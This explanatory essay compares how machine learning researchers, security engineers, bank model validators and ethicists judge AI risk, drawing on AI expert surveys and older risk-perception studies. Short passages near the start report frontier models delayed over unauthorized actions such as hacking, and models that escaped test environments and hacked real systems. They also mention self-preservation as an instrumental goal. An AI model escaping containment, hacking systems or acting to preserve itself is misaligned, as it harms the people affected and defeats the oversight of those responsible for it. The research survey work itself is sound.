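# How professional background shapes judgments of AI risk

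## What are the professions, and what is being compared?

People in several professions judge how dangerous artificial intelligence is. Machine learning researchers build and test AI systems, and security engineers look for ways to break or abuse them. Risk officers in banks and other firms decide whether a model is fit for use. Ethicists, economists, lawyers and policy specialists study how AI systems affect people and markets. Their judgments can differ widely, even within one profession. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the views of two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who believes the chance is effectively zero.

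In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. The answers to such surveys may depend on the respondents' background, which has three parts that are easily confused: training, occupation and employer. Knowing whether background affects the answers would help in choosing people for oversight roles, meaning posts whose holders can check, delay or stop the development or use of an AI system.

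### A model awaiting release

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company was delaying its newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the decision reflected worries that criminals might misuse the model and that the model might take unauthorized actions, such as hacking. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. Amodei said the delay could run past January.

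Such delays had become fairly common by then. On September 28, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this gain against unauthorized behavior. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public two days later.

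Suppose that four people receive the file on a model like these on the same morning, and that each has a different training.

Machine learning researchers learn early to question whether a model's results would hold up on problems it has never seen. One of the topics that Field took from Stanford's machine learning courses is empirical risk minimization, which means picking the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. A small error on those examples is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, so researchers keep some data back and measure the error there. They see it as a failure when a score collapses on fresh data or nobody can reproduce a result. They trust controlled experiments that others can rerun, and they usually think months ahead, to the next model or conference deadline. Field's list of AI safety concepts comes from literature reviews of AI safety.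 Even someone very good at machine learning may not have come across one of them, instrumental convergence, which is the prediction that advanced systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation.

The security engineer cares much less about averages, because an attacker needs only the one input in a million that works. The engineer starts with what the model can reach (which accounts and networks, and with whose credentials) and how somebody might talk it past the classifiers. Security training centers on threat models, which describe who might attack, what they want and what access they already have. One successful break-in counts as a failure, however well the system behaved on every other day. Engineers treat one working exploit as proof that a system is vulnerable, but they take a clean test to mean only that the testers found nothing.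 They focus on the near term because attackers are already at work. Johnson notes that during the summer of 2026 models from several companies got out of their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, so an engineer securing an AI agent now has to count the agent itself among the possible intruders.

A bank model validator checks models that colleagues have built, for instance to score borrowers or forecast losses, and begins by asking what the model is for. The main American reference is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank supervisors. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. Validators examine whether a model's design and assumptions are defensible, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor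 it for as long as the bank uses it. They accept documents and track records as evidence. They can fail an accurate model if it is used for the wrong purpose. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A general-purpose AI model awaiting release would be hard for a validator to assess, because it has no single purpose and hardly any outcomes to compare with its outputs. The agencies left generative AI outside the scope of the guidance.

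Ethicists may start with the people a model will affect and whether anyone consulted them. Training in moral philosophy, law or social science teaches people to identify whose rights and interests are at stake, who is harmed when things go wrong and who is accountable. By that standard, a system can fail while working as its designers intended, for example by ranking job applicants in a way that shuts out one group. Ethicists draw on audits, documented cases, testimony and argument. Many of them focus on the present. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. But philosophers who write about human extinction and future generations have much the same training and look centuries ahead.

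People from computer science, philosophy and other fields enter two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, so membership in either is a poor guide to what someone studied. AI ethics focuses mainly on fairness, rights, accountability and harm from AI already in use, while AI safety focuses mainly on accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI.

Real reactions are messier than the portraits. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments by academics on OpenAI's September delay. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem might not fix the problem. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, worried about swarms of interacting agents, whose behavior testers cannot always predict by studying one agent. Denis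 Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health, wanted governments to set enforceable rules. All three welcomed the delay but differed on what to look at next. A handful of quotations is not enough to show that their fields were the reason.

### What counts as AGI, a catastrophe or an existential risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. That definition is too vague for a survey, so researchers write their own. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI venues in October 2023, used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations are made of tasks, the dates should have been close, but the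 combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the two questions differed by 69 years. The people who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and only those who got the task question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Either difference might matter. The gap within this one profession is larger than one would expect between any two professions.

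*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses another definition. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. LEAP defines AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labor. The event panelists forecast is that more than half of them agree such a system exists. This definition excludes plumbing and surgery, which the definition of Grace and colleagues includes. Field required only AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", so a system that outdid every living physicist but could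 not run a sales office would meet Field's definition but not LEAP's.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and estimates of it depend on how large the harm must be to count. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The thresholds below come from Grace and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

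| Source | Event | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic outcome from one type of AI risk | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or civilization-scale harm to, say, democracy or privacy | Five years, to 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related global catastrophe | More than 10 percent of people alive die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
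| Forecasting Research Institute | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | The outcome itself | No deadline in the basic wording |

Saeri and colleagues would call a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute would call it a major harm event, because its definition of a catastrophe requires somewhat more than 800 million deaths. Estimates vary greatly with the threshold, even when the respondents are the same. The median LEAP expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, assuming rapid AI progress, a 5 percent chance of a global catastrophe by the same year. If one of those figures had come from economists and the other from security engineers, a careless reader might have mistaken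 a difference in definitions for a difference between professions.

Saeri and colleagues caution against comparing their estimates with those from earlier forecasting tournaments, where the threshold for catastrophe could be 800 million deaths. They also acknowledge that harms at the same level of their scale may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian takeover is at the same level as a million deaths, though some people would think it closer to a hundred million. Two experts can therefore give the same percentage with very different events in mind.

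### Probabilities, dates and rankings

Surveys of AI risk measure how likely people think an outcome is, when they expect it to happen, or how they rank their worries. Reports on these surveys often treat one kind of answer as if it were another, but probabilities, dates and rankings cannot be converted into one another.

Dates are the easiest answers to misread, because a date usually depends on a probability. The median LEAP expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI, as the panel defined it, arrives before 2100, and named 2050 as the middle year if it does arrive. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. The chance reaches 50 percent at the year by which 62.5 percent of the "if it arrives" cases have happened, roughly between 2050 and 2065. This calculation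 is approximate because medians from a whole panel do not combine exactly as one person's beliefs would. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave others years and asked for probabilities. An even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away according to the first group's answers and 34 years away according to the second's.

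Rankings are ambiguous in a different way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, they could not tell whether a respondent who answered "extreme concern" found the scenario especially likely, disastrous, or both. Someone can, without contradiction, rank deepfakes first because they are already here, rank extinction near the bottom, and still give extinction a probability of 5 percent. Five percent of eight billion lives is 400 million, so a person who multiplies likelihood by damage would rank extinction first, even at much lower odds, while a person who ranks by what is most likely to happen this year would not.

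The same panel can produce two different rankings. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth of 24 risks by severity. Everyone chose top concerns from the full set, while only people with relevant knowledge rated the severity of each risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem greater, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

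All of this is expert elicitation, the structured collection of numerical judgments from specialists where data are scarce. There are no data on how often advanced AI has caused a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on judgment instead of observed frequencies. A Delphi study is an elicitation in several rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran theirs with 272 experts between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the spread of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own ratings. This procedure clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions, and anonymity keeps participants from being swayed by a famous name.

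Superforecasters, by contrast, qualify through a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects and need no expertise in AI. LEAP includes 60 of them, chosen for their results in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A good record of forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead may not carry over to forecasting an unprecedented technology several decades ahead.

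### Four explanations for a gap

Before explaining a difference between professions, it helps to know how large it is compared with the disagreement inside each profession. The between-group share measures this by dividing the variance between the groups' averages by the total variance of all answers. For example, equal numbers of economists and security engineers might give average estimates of 4 and 6 percent for the probability of some disaster, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each group. The variance between groups is then 1, the variance within them is 100, and the between-group share is 1/101, or about 1 percent. With enough respondents, the two-point gap would be statistically significant, but knowing a person's profession would still barely help you predict their answer.

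Where a real gap remains, it has four possible explanations, and comparing averages is not enough to tell them apart. Training may have taught people to notice some dangers and overlook others. The gap may also come from self-selection, if people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or answer the questionnaire. An employer may shape employees' views through pay, loyalty, or what they get to see inside the company. A difference linked to employer rather than training is an affiliation effect. Finally, the groups may have answered different questions or read the same one differently.

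Several of these can affect the same survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than the rest of their field. Their participants also rated severity only for risks they knew well, about which specialists may be more concerned than usual. A cybersecurity specialist's high estimate for cyberattacks could therefore reflect knowledge of the subject, or the worry that led that person to enter the field and take the survey.

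## Did a scientist's field predict views of earlier technologies?

In the 1980s and 1990s, social scientists surveyed scientists about nuclear waste and industrial chemicals. They found that views on nuclear waste differed by field and that views on both topics differed by employer. As with AI risk, it was hard to separate the effects of training, employer and self-selection, and later critics doubted that the surveys could explain these differences.

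### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) evidently describes the same survey. The researchers mailed questionnaires to randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, drawn from its physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine and engineering sections. They report response rates of 67 percent in Colorado and 75 percent in New Mexico, high for a mail survey. Both states had federal nuclear facilities and bitter disputes over nuclear waste, so most respondents had probably already thought about the subject. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons, paid for the work.

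Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, and wanted stricter environmental management. Their higher ratings of nuclear risk may therefore reflect a broader outlook, including a moral view about consent, that they held before choosing their field. Knowing how radiation damages cells may have little to do with those ratings.

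Scientists' views varied by employer, whatever their field. Those at universities and in state or local government saw more nuclear risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private research laboratories. Federal and state governments had different roles, since the federal government produced much of the nuclear waste that state governments had to deal with. The direction of cause is unclear here too, because a physicist who worries about nuclear waste may not apply to a weapons laboratory.

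Barke and Jenkins-Smith report that the differences between fields were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 1,011 people split evenly into two groups, a difference can pass that test even if it explains only about 0.4 percent of the variation in their views. Scientists as a whole disagreed widely. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues report that 25 percent saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanent storage, and 43 percent saw slight risk or none.

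Differences between fields might only reflect scientists' politics. Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups' worry about nuclear energy partly stood in for a deeper criticism of American society. But Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators and not among scientists, which counts against the political explanation for their sample.

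### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

The effect of employers is easier to isolate in toxicology, because the people compared at least share a profession. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjorn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by the same three researchers, with Kraus listed as Neil, reports an "affiliation bias": toxicologists working for industry thought chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did.

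The bias was selective, with industry toxicologists doubting animal tests mainly when the result was bad news for a manufacturer. They did not simply distrust the tests, since they were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But they were less confident than the others when a test was said to show that a chemical causes cancer. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports that among Americans, only 22 percent of industry toxicologists agreed that such a result makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans, against 48.9 percent of academics and 52.7 percent of government employees.

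Slovic and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 and found a gap in the same direction as the American one, but smaller. In Canada, 42.1 percent of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 58.3 percent of academics and 56.4 percent of government employees. Only 150 of the 490 people they wrote to replied, and the groups had between 37 and 60 members, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The researchers also warn that toxicologists with different employers had different experience. Those in industry had done more product testing and more work with human subjects, while academics had done more research on animals and cells. Someone who has seen many animal results fail to carry over to people might have good reasons to doubt the next one.

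The Canadian survey also showed that members of one profession can disagree widely about the same data. Slovic and colleagues gave the toxicologists a table summarizing four animal experiments on an unnamed chemical, and official definitions of "clear", "some" and "equivocal" evidence of cancer. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program had already judged the four experiments, and only eight respondents matched the panel on all of them. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer were more likely to be women and to think nuclear power a high risk to society, although neither characteristic is relevant to the experimental results.

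The toxicologists who worried more about one hazard tended to worry more about others. They rated 38 hazards, and the ratings were positively correlated in 96 percent of the 703 possible pairs. Even the ratings for nuclear power and street drugs had a correlation of 0.32.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared people by their distance from the making of a technology. MacKenzie (1990), in *Inventing Accuracy*, traced the development of missile guidance through 140 interviews with engineers, military officers and defense officials. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, describes uncertainty as fairly high among the people closest to a technology's making, lowest among those somewhat further away (the trough), and highest among those furthest away. He calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that trust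 falls steadily with distance.

- **Close to the work** are the people who produce the knowledge, such as engineers who estimate how near its target a missile will land. They see considerable uncertainty, because they know which assumptions went into the estimate and what went wrong in the tests.
- **At a middle distance** are people who rely on the missile but did not produce the estimate, such as officers who plan around it. They see the least uncertainty. The number reaches them without its caveats, and their plans depend on it.
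- **Far away** are people alienated from the technology or committed to a rival one. They see the most uncertainty.

Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, is the standard example of the last group. He favored bombers and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post by a university reading group, objects that this example undermines the graph because Goldwater's doubts came from political commitments rather than distance. An engineer on a rival bomber project could be close to the technical work and still hostile to missiles. The objection is a good one, so any test of the trough should record people's commitments separately from their closeness to the work.

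Being uncertain about a technology is also different from thinking it dangerous. An engineer who doubted a missile's accuracy did not necessarily think it more likely to start a war. Researchers at University College London have since applied the certainty trough to AI. There too, someone who distrusts a model's safety tests may give a wide range for the chance of catastrophe without thinking that chance is high.

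Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, amended MacKenzie's account after interviewing and observing climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists around them. The modelers worked on general circulation models, the computer programs that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. Several groups in different places contribute to such a model, so a scientist may have built one part and only use the rest. That makes it hard to say who is close to the model and who is at a middle distance. Lahsen also found that builders were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings.

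The model users who complained most at the National Center for Atmospheric Research were mostly meteorologists with synoptic training, which focuses on weather maps and observations. Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes Lahsen's account of their complaint that the modelers had a "fortress mentality". They wanted to check the models against real weather and felt shut out. Like MacKenzie's doubtful engineers, they were close to the technology, but they were trained differently from the people who built it.

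Interviews and observation can show that builders sometimes fail to see flaws in their models, but not how common such overconfidence was. Isaac Held, a climate modeler, replied under the same post that some modelers oversell their research while others are too critical of their own, and that most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. On the blog Inkstain, Lahsen agreed that modelers as a whole know the pitfalls, and warned that people could use the study for a "cheap shot" against them.

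Lahsen's later work on scientists who questioned human-caused climate change also discusses their training. *Anatomy of dissent* (Curry, 2013) quotes a passage in which Lahsen singles out two kinds of research meteorologist among the doubters: theorists with a strong background in physics, and empirical researchers trained in weather prediction. Both groups included doubters despite their nearly opposite training. Because Lahsen is describing people who already had doubts, the passage does not show what share of either group was doubtful.

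### Were the experts really different?

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the laypeople in social and demographic traits that are known to correlate with risk judgments.

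Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, in which 93 percent of the experts were men, against 63 percent of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average and far more likely to be highly educated. Any of these differences could have produced the gap between the two groups' judgments. Thomson and colleagues list Barke and Jenkins-Smith among the researchers who published few or no demographic details. Their criticism concerned comparisons between experts and the public, but it applies equally to comparisons between fields. Women among the Canadian toxicologists tended to rate hazards higher than the men did, so if the life scientists in Colorado and New Mexico included more women than the physicists, gender may explain some of the gap between those fields.

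Rowe and Wright's first conclusion may be too strong for nuclear waste, where the public did see more risk than scientists. But the gap was small compared with the disagreement inside each group. In a calculation from Jenkins-Smith and colleagues' figures that weights scientists and the public equally, the difference between the groups accounts for about 3 percent of the disagreement about the urgency of government action. It accounts for 11 to 18 percent of the disagreement about the risk of the four stages of the waste process, from producing nuclear energy to permanent storage. These figures are a useful comparison for AI, because two groups of professionals would probably differ less than scientists and the general public.

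Two later experiments measured accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, asked insurance underwriters and university students to judge the risks of life-threatening events. The underwriters were only modestly more accurate and shared the students' biases. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all of them Turkish men who had attended the same military academy. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. The researchers could not match the groups on age, but their comparison is still far better than the earlier ones.

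Trainees rated five of 13 kinds of incident as significantly riskier than the pilots did. They rated electrical failures at 49.8 out of 100, for example, while the pilots rated them at 29.6. The two groups' ratings did not clearly differ for the other eight. The pilots' ratings tracked the real frequency of incidents more closely, so in this case experience did improve judgment. It may also have made them bolder, since pilots with more flight hours chose riskier options in hypothetical scenarios.

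Thomson and colleagues attribute the pilots' accuracy to feedback, since a committee investigates every accident and every unit receives its report. They draw on Bolger and Wright's framework, which holds that experts should judge well when the task resembles their daily work and they can learn from how past judgments turned out. When neither condition holds, there is no reason to expect a professional to judge better than a novice. AI experts get quick feedback on whether a new model can write working code, but none on their estimates of catastrophe. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic adds that worldviews and values influence scientists' judgments of risk most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

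### Predictions for AI

None of these studies covered AI, and some of the parallels are loose. For instance, ethicists are only roughly comparable to biologists, though both may think first of the people exposed to a hazard. Still, the earlier work suggests predictions that researchers could test against evidence about AI.

| Drawn from | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
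| Barke and Jenkins-Smith | Asked the same question, people trained to study those affected by a technology see more risk than computer scientists and engineers | No gap, or more worry among the computer scientists |
| Neil and colleagues | With the same training, AI company employees see less risk than academics and regulators, above all when a test result is bad for the product | Company employees worry as much or more |
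| MacKenzie | Builders trust safety results less than the managers and customers who rely on them, and alienated outsiders trust them least | Trust falls steadily with distance from the work |
| Lahsen | Some close users with a different training see flaws that builders miss | Builders find the same flaws at least as often |
| Slovic and colleagues | People who rate one AI harm as serious tend to rate the others as serious too | Worry about one harm goes with indifference to others |
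| Rowe and Wright | Gaps between professions shrink among people of similar age, gender and education, and AI experts forecast rare disasters no better than other informed people | Gaps survive the matching, or the experts forecast better |

The older surveys can't properly test the first two predictions because their respondents had already trained and taken jobs. To learn whether studying biology makes people wary of nuclear waste or wary people choose biology, a researcher would have to survey the same people before they enroll and again years later.

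## What do machine learning researchers think, and why do surveys of them conflict?

In January 2024, headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from the AI Impacts survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. In summer 2024, a University College London (UCL) team asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3 percent named existential risk. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered that its survey "suggests not".

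Most of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from the questions asked. The same researcher could easily have given both answers without changing their mind.

### What each team asked

Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and received replies from 15 percent of the 18,459 working addresses. They asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

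Each respondent also got one of three questions, picked at random, about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

| Event | Respondents | Gave it at least a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave slightly higher odds. Chance could explain a four-point gap between groups of this size. Still, the estimates are rough, and for many people "5 percent" may just mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

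Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, where it had been since 2016.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, chose not to ask for forecasts. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, offering no payment. They analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. Their response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3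 percent of those invited finished it, compared with about 14 percent for AI Impacts.

The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk made up 3.4 percent, behind hype and bias.

The UCL team also used a broader list, which included social scientists who study AI and researchers from other sciences who use it. Grace and colleagues surveyed only authors at the top AI venues, so the two surveys covered overlapping but different groups.

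### How both answers can be true

A question about the single biggest worry counts only first choices. If every researcher in the UCL survey had ranked extinction second, extinction would have scored zero. A probability question, by contrast, collects an estimate from every respondent, including those who never think about extinction unless asked.

The AI Impacts survey itself provides the best evidence that one group of people can produce both results. Grace and colleagues asked about half of their respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme concern". If Grace and colleagues had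 published only this list, news coverage would have focused on false information such as deepfakes.

UCL's respondents gave a similar answer when they were asked roughly the same question and had a list to choose from. Their top three harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Other answers in the AI Impacts survey are also consistent with researchers taking catastrophe seriously without dwelling on it. Some respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced system would carry out people's instructions to the letter, even when the result was not what they intended. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a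 higher priority, and 55 percent thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still think it could end in disaster. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

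The 3 percent figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Existential risk was a separate category from alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). The AI Impacts questions about extinction or disempowerment would cover some of the answers in all five categories. Together the five come to at most 12 percent, which is still a small minority, and probably less, because the coders could put one answer in up to three categories. An answer about terrorists using AI to engineer a virus might have been put under malicious use instead.

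O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but their data do not fully support this. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind, but AGI under almost any definition would not be a normal technology.

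### Who answered differently

The UCL team compared answers by employer, by gender and by belief about AGI. These were the main differences in what people named as their biggest worry:

| Comparison | Worry | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and universities | Hype | 7% | 4% |
| Firms and universities | Jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Firms and universities | Environment | 0% | 2% |
| Women and men | Bias | 8% | 4% |
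| AGI inevitable and not inevitable | Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| AGI inevitable and not inevitable | Hype | 2% | 10% |
| AGI inevitable and not inevitable | Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Women named bias twice as often as men, but 92 percent of women named something else. In a rough calculation from these rounded figures, gender explains about half of 1 percent of the variation in who named bias. Employer explains slightly less of the variation in who named hype. Belief about AGI explains several times more of the variation in who named hype, but still only about 3 percent.

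According to Tech Brew (2025), people who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks overall. Expecting AI to become very powerful seems to raise both hopes and fears, while those who doubt this worry that everyone else is exaggerating.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI company employees see less risk than academics, as the older research on toxicologists suggested they would. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and almost none of them named environmental harm. Both results fit the prediction. But industry researchers also named hype more often than university researchers did, although their employers have the most to gain from it. The UCL team found no significant difference between sectors on several other questions. For example, 47 percent of academics and 43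 percent of industry researchers said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission.

In the AI Impacts survey, the main result was the same for industry and academic researchers, who both gave a median probability of 5 percent to extinction or similar disempowerment. The only visible difference was that industry researchers gave slightly higher odds to good outcomes.

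Where respondents had studied mattered more. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10 percent chance of extinction, compared with 5 percent among those who took it in North America and Europe. They also expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than everyone else did. In all three of their surveys since 2016, Grace and colleagues have found that people who studied in Asia expect it earlier than people who studied in North America. These differences may have little to do with what Asian universities teach, because people who grew up in different countries also differ in the news they read and how they answer questionnaires.

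Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, and those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. As Grace and colleagues point out, thinking about a danger may make people worry, but worried people also think about it more. The difference disappears on the question about five outcomes, where the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in both groups. (Another table in the same appendix has 71 percent of the more thoughtful group giving that outcome more than 10 percent, which is impossible if their median was 5.)

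Seniority had little effect. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The figure was 56 percent among those with over 10,000 citations and 48 percent among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

O'Donovan and colleagues also see support for MacKenzie's certainty trough, but their survey is a poor test of it. They didn't measure how certain each person was, and members of a group that names 50 different worries may each be quite sure of their own. They also compared researchers only with the general public, which leaves out the people in the trough, who rely on a technology without having built it.

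### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and noted that nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

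Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation. Some critics distrusted the survey because backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has campaigned on existential risk from AI, partly funded AI Impacts.

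Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the question deserves at least one survey, though "not necessarily to the exclusion of all else". She answered the charge of bias by pointing to arguments she has published against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and said that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

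The two objections concern who answered and what they were asked. Grace and colleagues checked the first fairly thoroughly. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed what else the survey covered. They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66 percent as common. Mitchell was right about senior people, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. But neither sector nor seniority made much difference to the answers, and women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, made up only about a tenth of each sample.

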